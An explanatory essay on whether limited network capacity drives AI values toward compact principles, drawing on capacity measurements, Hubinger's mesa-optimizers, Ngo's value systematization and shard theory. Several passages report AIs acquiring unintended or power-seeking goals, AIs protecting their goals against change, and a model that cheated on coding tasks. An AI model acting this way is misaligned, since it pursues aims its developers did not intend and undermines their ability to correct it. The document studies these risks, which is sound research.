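# Finite network capacity as a pressure toward compressed values, and whether scale relieves it

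## What it means for a network to have room for its values

A neural network stores everything it has learned in a fixed set of adjustable numbers. One argument in AI safety research is that this limit should push training toward storing values as a few compact principles, which take up less room than a long list of verdicts on particular cases. This matters for how an AI system behaves in unfamiliar situations because a principle, unlike a list, applies to every case, including those nobody has checked. How strongly the argument applies to today's very large models depends on how much room they have, and on what "room" means.

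### Weights, training and values

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Most of them are weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two units. Training changes the parameters by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on a batch of examples (the loss), calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce it, moves each one a small step that way, and repeats. Weight decay also pulls weights towards zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it away from zero.

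Developers train language models in two broad phases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large and varied body of data, mostly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller, selected datasets and with feedback on its answers.

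Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* how they trained a model with 16 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 7.1 trillion tokens, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak step size of 0.0004, which together shrink every weight by up to 0.004 percent per step. For post-training they used 2.9 million example answers, 150,000 pairs of responses in which one is better, and 29,800 prompts for reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They set weight decay to zero during reinforcement learning.

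In this argument, a network's values are whatever in it determines which outcomes or actions it favours. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* (2023), the source of much of the discussion, defines values as concepts an agent treats as desirable in themselves, and suggests modelling a chat assistant as balancing obedience, brevity, kindness and so on. Having values in this sense doesn't imply inner experience. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) makes the same distinction between function and experience for states that resemble feeling good or bad: researchers can study what such states do in a system without first settling whether the system is conscious. Only function matters for the question of room. Whatever in the weights makes the model grant one request and refuse another takes up space.

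### Capacity

The unit of space is the bit, the information in one yes/no answer. A network's capacity is the most information, in bits, that a network of its size can store about its training data. To measure it, researchers train the network on material with no pattern in it, so that memorising is the only way to do well. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, do this with random labels on small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. If each label is one of V possibilities, memorising n of them takes n × log2 V bits. To find how much of this a trained network has stored, they score each example as

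log2 V + log2 p,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A blind guess has p = 1/V and scores zero; a certain and correct answer scores the full log2 V. They add up the scores over a dataset, try datasets of many sizes, and take the largest total as the capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, apply the same idea to random strings of tokens, and get a figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

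A capacity figure describes a network together with its training procedure. Gradient descent may miss the best way of packing in the data, so the measured number is a lower bound on what the network could store, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. Capacity also has no simple link to the number of weights in use. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle encode a whole corpus as one long string of bits inside a single weight. The measured few bits per parameter suggest that gradient descent doesn't do this, but the possibility is a good reason to count bits rather than weights.

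Song and Ye define the capacity fraction as the number of bits needed to memorise a dataset divided by the network's capacity. A network is overparameterised only in relation to a specific training dataset, when this fraction is below 1, meaning the network has more capacity than it needs to memorise that data.

The 16-billion-parameter model, for example, could store about 58 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because Morris and colleagues measured much smaller networks of a simpler design. The model's loss at the end of pretraining was about 1.7 nats per token, so roughly 2.5 bits of each token remained unpredictable to it. Over 7.1 trillion tokens, that comes to some 17 trillion bits, which would fill the model's capacity about 300 times over, even without counting what it did learn to predict. By contrast, the 150,000 preference pairs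 need only 150,000 bits, since each pair amounts to one yes/no verdict about which response is better. The model has room for nearly 400,000 such sets.

Some post-training data takes up more capacity. The 2.9 million example answers would fill the model if each contained about 20,000 bits that the model could not already predict. At the pretraining loss, that is an answer of about 8,000 tokens. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 records of agents at work, averaging 45,000 tokens each. At 2.5 bits per token, those records would take up around a tenth of that model's capacity. They would still fit, but with far less room to spare than the preference pairs leave.

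### A table of verdicts and a rule with exceptions

Suppose an assistant faces 10,000 situations in which it could pass on some piece of information, and each has a right answer, yes or no. Case-by-case encoding stores a separate answer for each situation, as in a lookup table, and so takes 10,000 bits.

A compact encoding stores a short rule that gives the verdicts, plus a list of any exceptions. The rule "Share it unless it concerns someone else's private life" has 55 characters, so it fits within 500 bits at eight bits a character. Suppose it gives the wrong answer in 200 of the 10,000 cases, one of which might be a paramedic asking about an unconscious patient's allergies. The right verdict in each of these cases is the opposite of the rule's, so the list only has to identify which 200 they are. There are "10,000 choose 200" ways to pick 200 cases out of 10,000, and specifying one of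 them takes log2 of that number, about 1,400 bits. Together, the rule and exceptions take about 1,900 bits, less than a fifth of the size of the table.

Statisticians call this a two-part code, whose length is the bits for the model plus the bits for the data once the model is known. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, the model's length acts as a penalty on complexity. A longer rule reduces the total only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds.

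With a million cases and the same 2 percent of exceptions, the table grows a hundredfold and the list of exceptions grows by nearly as much, while the rule stays at 500 bits.

| What the network stores | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A verdict for every case | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| The rule and all its exceptions | about 1,900 bits | about 142,000 bits |
| The rule alone | 500 bits, 200 verdicts wrong | 500 bits, 20,000 verdicts wrong |

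The rule accounts for a quarter of the compact total in the small case and about a third of one percent in the large one. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the general version: as the data grow, a two-part code comes to behave like whichever candidate compresses the data most, because the candidate is named only once and the bits this takes become a smaller share of the total. Below about 580 cases, the table would be shorter. With 10,000 cases, the rule would still save bits if it were wrong on as many as 3,600 of them, so a principle's ability to compress a set of verdicts is weak evidence that it captures what the verdicts were about.

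The count leaves out the capacity needed to recognise each case. The table is small only if something has already turned a messy conversation into "case 4,071", and the rule is short only for a reader who knows what a private life is. Ngo similarly argues that the simplicity of a value depends on the concepts a network already uses to predict the world. In a real network, recognising cases may well take far more capacity than storing the verdicts. The table also needs all 10,000 cases told apart, while the rule needs one property detected, plus whatever it takes to spot the 200 exceptions. The true gap between the two encodings could therefore be wider or narrower than the difference in bits.

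### Which verdicts survive

The rule with its full list of exceptions is a lossless compression of the table, because it reproduces all 10,000 verdicts exactly. Dropping the list reduces the total to 500 bits but makes the compression lossy, and the paramedic gets a refusal. Keeping only the 100 most important exceptions is one of the options in between, and takes about 1,300 bits.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining a language model is a form of lossy compression, in which the model keeps what helps it predict the next token and loses the rest. Its other examples of lossy compression are MP3, which discards frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and JPEG, which drops colour variations too subtle to notice.

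Whether compression is lossy matters most for values, because only lossy compression changes verdicts the model already had. A lossless re-encoding stores the same verdicts in a different form, though the resulting rule will also decide cases that the table never listed.

The arithmetic also indicates which verdicts the network loses. Suppose it stores only the rule and gives the rule's answer 98 percent probability. Each exception in the training data then adds log2 50, or about 5.6 bits, of surprise, and each ordinary case adds about 0.03 bits. One pass through the 10,000 cases adds up to roughly 1,400 bits, the same as the list of exceptions. So if every case appears once, the total is the same whether the network stores the exceptions or gets them wrong. If every case appears ten times, the surprise adds up to 14,000 bits and the list still takes only 1,400, so exceptions that keep coming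 up in training are worth storing. By this measure, storing an exception that turns up once in a million conversations saves almost nothing, even if developers care about it a great deal.

Gradient descent does not literally minimise a two-part code, so this account is a prediction about networks and could be false. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below five, in images that also carried an unreliable colour cue and a small watermark that was informative but hard to learn. As they added training examples, the networks switched from one kind of cue to another as the code lengths predict. This task is very different from learning an assistant's values, but the result is evidence that code lengths describe something real about training.

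### A shortage of room and a preference for simple solutions

Two forces could lead a network to a compact encoding. One is budget pressure, which arises because parameters used for one thing are unavailable for another. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments* (2023), finds this the most compelling reason to expect training to favour simplicity. In his argument, an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other work, which improves the model's performance.

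Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural network training to settle on simple solutions even when there is room for complicated ones. Carlsmith's illustration is a set of dots lying roughly along a line, which gradient descent is much more likely to fit with a straight line than with an elaborate curve. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work indicating that the usual network designs, including overparameterised ones, are heavily skewed towards simple functions, and that some of this skew is present in networks with random weights, so the tendency may partly precede training. Weight decay also acts even when a network has spare capacity, since it shrinks every weight however many there are.

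Finding a tidy principle inside a trained network does not show whether budget pressure or simplicity bias produced it. Adding parameters and changing nothing else should ease budget pressure, but there is no reason to expect this to weaken simplicity bias, and it may even strengthen that bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a study of forecasting networks, remarks that larger models seem to bring an additional bias towards simple solutions. Anyone who expects bigger models to keep their values in more detail because they have more room is assuming that budget pressure simplified those values.

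A network with enough capacity to store its values is still under some pressure to compress them. The 150,000 preference verdicts would take up a tiny fraction of a 16-billion-parameter model's storage, but its pretraining text could fill that storage hundreds of times over, so every bit used for a verdict could instead store information about the text. The strength of the pressure depends on how much a freed bit would improve the model's other predictions. Freeing so few bits would probably improve them very little.

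### Three things that "scale" can mean

Adding parameters raises a network's capacity and lowers the fraction of it that any given dataset uses. Scaling in this sense should ease a shortage of room.

Adding examples favours detailed values if the examples repeat cases already in the data, because the table stays the same size and more of the exceptions become worth storing. It favours the rule if the examples are new cases that the rule already covers, because the table gets longer and the rule doesn't change.

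Task diversity is the number of distinct tasks in the mixture a network trains on. Suppose the 10,000 verdicts came from ten unrelated tasks, each with its own 500-bit rule. The rules would take 5,000 bits and the exceptions 1,400, which would erase most of the advantage over the table. A single broader 500-bit rule that covered all ten tasks equally well would bring the total back to 1,900, so a broad principle, if one exists, saves more bits when the tasks are more diverse. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, more diverse training conditions also reduce the number of examples a network needs before it switches from a shortcut to a feature that holds everywhere. With enough further examples, though, the network in their theory then switches to a more complicated solution that exploits the quirks of each training condition.

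A new model usually has more parameters than its predecessor, more training text and a wider range of tasks in post-training. According to the International AI Safety Report, recent gains in capability have also come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Any of these changes could cause a difference in values between one released model and the next, so experiments that vary only the number of parameters, the amount of text or the range of tasks, while holding the other two fixed, give clearer evidence.

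## The argument that intelligence compresses goals, and the replies to it

Several AI safety researchers have argued that training will tend to produce networks that pursue one broad aim. Such a network can take fewer bits to describe than one with a separate habit for every situation, much as a short rule can replace a long table of verdicts. Some versions of the argument depend on networks running short of capacity, while others would hold for a network of any size.

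### Optimisers as compressed policies

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They discuss mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for actions that score well on an objective stored in their weights. That objective can differ from the one the developers trained the network on. They describe such a network as "a highly-compressed version of whatever policy it ends up implementing", where a policy is the complete mapping from situations to actions. The weights hold only a search procedure and an objective, and the network works out what to do when a situation arises.

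One of their examples is a network that must get through a single long maze. If the maze has 10,000 left-or-right turns, listing them takes 10,000 bits, while a general path-finding program might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. Training that favours short descriptions could therefore produce a network able to solve any maze, even though it had only seen one. They expect compression to bring little benefit when a task has no structure, such as learning to classify random noise.

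One reason given for expecting training to favour short descriptions is budget pressure. A model's size puts a hard limit on how complex a function it can represent, so training that selects for performance will get as much as it can from that size, which favours compressed policies. Penalties that developers add on purpose and the network's design are listed as separate sources of simplicity.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a bigger network is more likely to represent the developers' objective faithfully instead of approximating it. But it is also more likely to contain a mesa-optimizer, because training can reach a wider range of algorithms.

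They also give a toy calculation about the range of tasks. Suppose training can apply P bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of selection for itself, every time it runs, costs f(x). Training spreads whatever remains over the N situations, so each situation receives

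(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. One more bit of x adds 1 to this sum and subtracts f′(x)/N, so it pays whenever f′(x) is smaller than N. A wider range of situations therefore makes internal search more worthwhile. The number of parameters appears nowhere in the formula, so on this account an optimiser could emerge in a network with plenty of room, provided its training was varied enough. The authors themselves call many of the model's assumptions questionable.

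A network that searches still needs an objective, and they argue that compression tends to favour the wrong one. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red and the network earns a point for reaching a door. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same score. Many objectives fit the training data equally well and few of them match what the developers meant, so some unintended objective will usually be simpler than the intended one.

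They compare training with human evolution. Caring directly about spreading one's genes would have required an inborn model of DNA, which early humans could not learn from experience, whereas food and pain relate directly to the senses. Evolution also had to specify the brain through the genome, whose limited capacity added pressure to compress. Training sets a network's weights directly, so it lacks that pressure.

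An objective that is short to write down can take a lot of computation to pursue. A child who cared only about her genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers her chances of reproducing twenty years later. A built-in dislike of pain spares her that computation. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues think complex environments may favour proxies such as food and pain over the objective they stand in for. Pressure to save computation can therefore leave an agent with several specific values, even though a single objective would take fewer bits to store.

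### From several values to one

Ngo's *Value systematization* defines systematization as the process by which an agent learns to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about total welfare, a principle that explains many of those intuitions and overrules others. In an AI, curiosity, an interest in gaining more tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might merge into the aim of gaining power over the world. Some mergers would be benign. For example, obedience and human morality might merge into the aim of doing what a person would have wanted under ideal conditions. Ngo also calls the process "grokking values", after networks that memorise their training data and only much later generalise.

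He expects that an AI's values would at first restrain one another, since a drastic act such as seizing power would conflict with many of them. Systematization could remove this restraint. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful.

In 2024 Ngo published a more extreme version, as a reconstruction of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. He said he was not claiming to endorse it, or that Yudkowsky would. Its steps are roughly these:

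1. As an AI becomes more intelligent, its representations of the world become more compressed, because predicting well means finding regularities.
2. An AI's goals are among the things it represents, so its goals become more compressed too.
3. The simplest goals are broad ones that score every part of the universe separately, such as filling it with copies of some tiny pattern.
4. As AIs become more intelligent, their goals therefore drift towards filling the universe with something worthless to humans.

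Yudkowsky's name for such patterns is "molecular squiggles". The claim that goals of this kind are the simplest relies on decomposability. A goal is decomposable if the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the parts,

U = u(r1) + u(r2) + u(r3) + …,

where the same short function u scores every region, every moment and every possible outcome. Maximising the number of copies of a pattern has this form. A preference for a varied civilisation doesn't, because the worth of one town depends on what the others are like, and a description of the goal has to include those relations.

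One reader objected that a goal about particular arrangements of matter may be far from simple for a network, which turns digital inputs into digital outputs. Ngo had already made a related point in *Value systematization*. Even a superintelligent AI would model the world at many scales, from molecules to societies, so "maximise power" might be about as simple for it as any molecular pattern, and "maximise human flourishing" might be nearly as simple. If so, compression favours broad goals without favouring the absurd ones.

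### Conservatism, narrowing and the effect of scale

Ngo describes systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals. A scientist simplifying a theory has to fit the data, but an agent simplifying its values is constrained only by its earlier values, so the outcome depends on how much weight it gives them. Ngo thinks most people give them a lot of weight, which is why few become utilitarians.

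Ngo suggests several reasons a network might be conservative. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so representations of values will usually change slowly. Earlier layers can be harder to alter than later ones, which would protect any core values there. Developers may also build conservatism in, since a model whose values change suddenly during training is unreliable. In a sequel to the 2024 argument, Ngo added that AIs would try to protect their own goals, even if that made them somewhat less intelligent, because a large change would harm what they currently care about. This objection applies however intelligent the AI becomes. But he says it counts mainly against the drift to molecular squiggles, and much less against milder kinds of misaligned goal.

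Simplicity can also make a value narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and developers then fine-tune it in environments where money is the only resource. "Acquire resources" and "acquire money" now earn the same reward, and if "money" is the simpler idea, the broad value may disappear. An agent that has merged all but one of its values into a single principle might likewise drop the remaining one, since keeping it would take up a disproportionate share of the description of its values. Ngo sees a possible benefit, since an AI that behaves well only to serve a hidden aim might lose that aim if it rarely affects what the AI does.

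Compression alone doesn't predict broad values, because the outcome also depends on what the training tasks have in common. Training on tasks that involve money, tools and influence might reward a general interest in resources, but if the tasks involve only money, training wouldn't favor anything broader than an interest in money.

*Value systematization* concedes that human brains are much more constrained in size and data than artificial networks, so AIs probably won't need to prioritise simplicity as much as people do to match human abilities in most domains. Ngo therefore expects early versions of highly capable AI to be more conservative than humans.

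His point about data fits the trade-off between rules and exceptions, since a network with many examples can learn more detail than one that has to generalise from a few. His point about size is weaker, because values compete with pretraining text for capacity even in a very large language model. The concession also doesn't affect the other sources of simplicity that Ngo lists, including the simplicity bias of gradient descent, weight decay, and training that rewards an AI for describing its intentions before it acts, which may favour intentions that are quick to explain.

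### Whether compression changes a goal

Several readers of the 2024 argument replied that compression should leave a goal unchanged. One imagined an AI that has to pick a number from 1 to 10 and wants it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. After becoming more intelligent, the AI represents the same goal as "pick an even number". The description is shorter, but the AI accepts the same numbers as before.

That is true as long as the choice stays between 1 and 10. Offered the number 12, an AI with the list would refuse it and an AI with the rule would accept it. The two differ only in situations that the original goal never covered, which are the ones that worry safety researchers. The example shows that the old list doesn't determine the new behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect that behaviour to be bad.

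Ngo answered that many goals cannot survive a change of concepts intact. Someone who believes the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. Once they learn that it is round, keeping that exact goal means maintaining a detailed picture of a world in which the physics is wrong and every photograph from space is fake. It is more natural to adapt the goal to something simple in the new picture, such as going into space or reaching the poles. This process loses information, because different old goals can become the same new one. His critic accepted that distinct ideas might merge but still expected the goal to change only slightly.

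The flat earth example favours Ngo's argument because the goal depends on something that doesn't exist. He argued that a weaker version of the problem affects concepts that are merely messy. Air is a mixture of 78 percent nitrogen, 21 percent oxygen and small amounts of other gases, so a goal about air has to specify which other mixtures, pressures and temperatures count. Defining the goal in terms of "gas" avoids this. A language model, though, may already have learned much of this detail, because predicting human text requires knowing how people use the word "air", including in awkward cases. A goal that refers to the ordinary concept may therefore need little extra description.

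A related objection is that beliefs and goals are under different pressures. Observation corrects beliefs, and a mind that compresses them well predicts better, but nothing in the world corrects goals. Ngo first answered that the line between the two is blurry. A goal used as a means to something else works much like a belief that achieving it would help, and even a final goal resembles a belief that some outcome would be good. He also argued that an agent with many goals and no procedure for resolving conflicts between them will act incoherently, and an agent that pursues its goals hard will keep running into cases its categories don't fit. It can either look for a principle or settle each case arbitrarily, which makes its goals steadily more complicated.

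Commenters on *Value systematization* doubted that agents must replace their values with simpler principles. One argued that if an agent values X, Y and Z and discovers that some simpler W generates all three, it has no reason to care about W instead. At most it would use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Another suggested that a person with two clashing moral rules could add a special case for the clash, and compared this to the way experts' rules become more detailed and gain exceptions as their skill grows. Ngo replied that the lower-level values are often too vague to check against. For example, a person may not have settled what counts as lying before systematizing. He expects highly capable minds to notice the parts of their thinking that don't make sense and repair them.

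The comparison with experts is a serious problem for the claim that ability brings simplicity, because experts are more capable than novices and often know more exceptions. It also fits the arithmetic, since experts have met the same exceptions many times. Ngo's argument is stronger in new situations, where no list of exceptions exists yet.

The strongest objection to linking this argument to network capacity is that a more intelligent mind may represent each thing more compactly but represent many more things, so the total size of its representations can grow. One critic pointed out that a person's understanding of calculus is no more compressed than a mouse's, because a mouse has none. The same seems to hold for goals. A dog's goals appear more complex than a paramecium's, and a mathematician may have goals that other people cannot state.

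Ngo's sequel drops the claim that a mind's total store of knowledge shrinks, because heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. Chemistry follows in principle from the basic laws of particle physics, but deriving it each time would be slow, so people and language models store vast numbers of facts in forms they can use immediately. A new general principle may add to these facts rather than replace them. Ngo replaces compression with systematicity, the extent to which a mind organises its representations in a hierarchy, with simple ones at the top from which it could derive the rest. His example is a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution. She keeps all the facts she knows about the park's animals, but she can now organise them under ideas such as kin altruism and make better guesses about species that have just moved in.

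With this change, the argument no longer depends on limited network capacity. A systematic set of values could take up more space than an unsystematic one, because the agent would store both the principle and the detailed values beneath it. The reason to expect systematic values is that principles help in new cases, in large networks as well as small ones. The change also weakens the prediction. The ranger doesn't stop believing her old facts when she finds a theory that explains them, and an agent might similarly keep its specific values after finding a principle behind them. Predicting a dangerous change therefore also requires evidence that the principle would override those values when the two conflict.

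Ngo was reconstructing Yudkowsky's argument, but he acknowledges in *distributed vs centralized agents* (2026) that Yudkowsky does not share his emphasis on compression. In their 2024 exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that the important part of his prediction is that the AI's goals have no value to humans, whether or not they are simple. He would not be shocked if they were far more complicated than human goals, since gradient descent might produce preferences much faster than natural selection did and some of them might survive the AI's own reflection. His rough guess was that an uncontrolled superintelligence had about a one in four chance of devoting most of its resources to tiny squiggles.

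### Many drives instead of one

Under shard theory, by contrast, there may never be a single goal to compress. Quintin Pope, one of its leading researchers, described values on the podcast AXRP in 2023 as "contextually-activated decision influences" and compared them to entries in a lookup table. Each influence, or shard, responds to certain situations or trains of thought and pushes behaviour in some direction, because past reward reinforced that behaviour.

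The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of a person who hides the Oreos to avoid eating them. Pope argued that if the person had one fixed value for eating biscuits and another for staying fit, they could simply weigh the two, and hiding the Oreos would be pointless. The behaviour makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates one shard and planning a diet activates another, which steers the person away from situations that would activate the first.

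Pope used to think that shards would bargain until they behaved like one consistent goal. He now thinks this would take too much computation, because weighing shards against each other correctly means predicting which situations will arise in future, and the space of possible situations to check is probably exponentially large. As in the example of the child and her toe, limited computation favours keeping many separate values.

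Researchers can swap neighbouring layers in the middle of a transformer without doing much damage, which Pope takes as a sign that the model combines many semi-independent routes to an answer. A language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another sometimes relies on how many words the two share, although it already has a sound internal representation of implication. Networks that hold several representations of the same thing are evidently not under overwhelming pressure to merge them. These findings are suggestive, but they concern how networks process language and don't directly show how a network would store its values.

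Pope accepts that deep learning has a simplicity bias and sees it as grounds for optimism. He thinks a disposition to want to remain good is simple to learn, and much simpler than the full detail of good behaviour. Ngo, who is sympathetic to the idea of shards, replies in *Value systematization* that bargaining among shards could leave some with almost no power. Both think training favours simple solutions, but they expect different ones.

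In the 2026 notes, Ngo compares single-goal and many-goal agents by their efficiency and robustness, not by the network capacity they need. He describes centralised agents, whose parts have little autonomy, as more efficient, and distributed agents as more robust in situations nobody predicted. He uses the term "coalitional agency" for an agent with both advantages, and says that robustness has so far been hard to define formally. If robustness matters enough, an agent could benefit from keeping several semi-independent values even where merging them would save capacity.

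*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) examines how reinforcement learning might select between general and piecemeal motivations, with capacity as one consideration among several. A general motivation, such as seeking whatever training rewards, could produce well-rewarded behaviour in every context with fewer parameters than a collection of specific drives. Carlsmith has estimated how many parameters this might save. Speed favours specific drives, because a drive suited to one context takes less reasoning to act on.

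The essay's main argument for general motivations is about how training works in new environments. When an AI enters a new training environment, it has no drive specific to that environment, but it may already know which actions would earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever motivation leads it to take those actions, and only a general one is available. Each new environment strengthens the same general motivation, while a specific drive gains strength only in its own environment. This mechanism depends on a steady supply of unfamiliar environments. It would work even in a network with unlimited capacity, so adding parameters shouldn't weaken it.

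That supply may be small. Developers might use only a handful of reward functions, such as a fixed model that scores answers and a set of software tests, and one motivation for each could then earn the maximum reward. The essay also cites an Anthropic experiment that produced a model that tended to cheat on coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation, which shows that a network can keep different motivations for different contexts. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations. Ngo regards such reflection as one way systematization could happen, since an AI might reason its way to a simpler set of values and further training might then encode them in its weights.

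## What language models do when their memory fills up

If the versions of the argument that rest on budget pressure are right, they should hold for any network, whatever it is learning. The network can store its examples one at a time until it runs out of room, and then it has to store what they have in common. Morris and colleagues tested this on language models, first with examples that have nothing in common and then with ordinary text.

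### Random strings

Memorization is hard to measure with text because a model can produce a passage it never stored. Morris and colleagues imagine a training document that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that later produces the same digits may have memorized the document, or it may have calculated the answer.

Random strings rule out the second explanation. Each string had 64 tokens, each picked independently at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so neither the earlier tokens in a string nor other strings help predict the next token. Each token carries log2 2048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits, and a model can predict a string better than chance only if it has stored part of that string.

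The model's probabilities show how much it has stored, as they do with random labels. If a string takes 704 bits to encode before training and only 300 afterwards, the weights hold the other 404.

Morris and colleagues trained networks with between about 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, each on datasets of many sizes. Every network memorised the small datasets completely, so the total stored grew in step with the data. Past a certain dataset size, the total stopped growing, however many strings they added. This plateau is the network's capacity. The largest network had a capacity of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, and capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which gives the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.

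They also tested the figure on a network of about 670,000 parameters, which should hold about 2.4 million bits. They kept the number of strings at 4,096 and made the strings longer. With 32-token strings, the dataset contains 1.44 million bits, and the network stored all of them. With 128-token strings, it contains 5.8 million bits, and the network stored 2.36 million.

Storing each weight as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Doubling the storage increased capacity by only 9 percent, so most of the bits in a weight don't hold retrievable information.

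The 3.6 figure does not hold for every network. Song and Ye followed the same procedure with random labels on their own small transformers and got about 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter as much. The 3.6 figure also describes networks that saw their data many times. On the two largest datasets, of 4 and 8 million strings, the network that Morris and colleagues examined most closely had not reached its plateau when training ended, and they expect that more passes would have raised the total. Yet a million training steps of 2,048 strings each is about 250 passes through 8 million strings.

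### Ordinary text

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation of text by comparing a model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. They don't use chance as the baseline because any competent model predicts text far better than chance. Suppose the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage, and the smaller model, which had the passage in its training set, needs 100. The 50-bit difference counts as memorisation of that passage. Any predictive ability the reference model shares counts as generalisation.

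Networks of various sizes were trained on growing numbers of 64-token web passages, with all duplicates removed. Memorisation rose with the number of passages until the network was full, then fell. Loss on unseen passages started to improve only once the network was full, at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on the network's size.

Other measurements agree. Networks with very small training sets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the completion rate fell until it matched the rate for unseen passages, so the networks could have completed the passages they still completed without training on them. Morris and colleagues also used a model's loss to guess whether a passage had been in its training data. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method scored 0.96 on a small dataset and 0.55 on one nine times as large, where 0.5 is no better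 than guessing.

Part of the measured fall in memorisation comes from the method, which compares the models under test with reference models, one of which is larger than they are. A small model trained on a great deal of text predicts most passages worse than this larger reference does, and the method then records zero memorisation even if the small model retains some detail. The loss on unseen text doesn't depend on a reference, so it is stronger evidence.

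That loss follows a pattern called double descent. As a network grows, its error on new data falls, rises as the network starts to fit accidental features of the training set, and then falls again. The textbook account includes only the first fall and the rise. Researchers usually produce double descent by enlarging the network. Morris and colleagues instead enlarged the dataset and found that the error on new passages rose as the data approached the network's capacity, then dropped quickly once the data exceeded it.

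One theory is that a network that cannot store its passages individually has to share information between them. Suppose 1,000 training passages contain the phrase "as a matter of fact", and storing the last word separately takes 10 bits each time, or 10,000 bits in all. A single association between "as a matter of" and "fact" might take 100 bits. While the network has spare room, both methods reduce the training loss equally. Once it is full, using the association frees 9,900 bits for other passages, which reduces the loss further. The association also works on passages the network has never seen.

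This is the best evidence that filling a network's capacity forces compact encoding. Extra passages also supply more evidence of the patterns in text, which would help a network of any size. But that alone doesn't explain why the turn comes later in larger networks, whereas limited capacity does. The result also extends beyond models that predict the next token. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that as the training sets of diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text, grew, the models got worse at restoring passages they had trained on and better at restoring new ones, until the two rates met.

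*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, possibly because common training practices such as stopping early suppress it. Researchers therefore have to look for the bump in the loss. Networks also don't need a full memory to find a general solution, since some small ones generalise with plenty of room left.

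### How far the data outgrow the model

Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of its training text.

Seven terabytes is far less than 15 trillion tokens of text would occupy in ordinary files. *Training tokens per parameter*, a table of models from the research group Epoch AI, puts 200 million tokens in a gigabyte, which would make the total 75 terabytes. But 7 terabytes works out at 3.7 bits per token, which is reasonable for text after good compression, and compressed size is the right comparison because a model doesn't need to store what it can predict. If a token carries about 3.7 bits and a parameter holds about 3.6, the ratio of data to capacity is close to the number of training tokens per parameter, which makes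 it easy to calculate for other models.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| The 8-billion example | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 | 9 billion | 22 trillion | 2,400 |
| Yi-34B | 2023 | 34 billion | 3.1 trillion | 91 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 35 billion | 22 trillion | 630 |
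| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters has risen steeply for a model of a given size, because developers now train small models on nearly as much text as large ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models, four of which were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, although the largest has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest.

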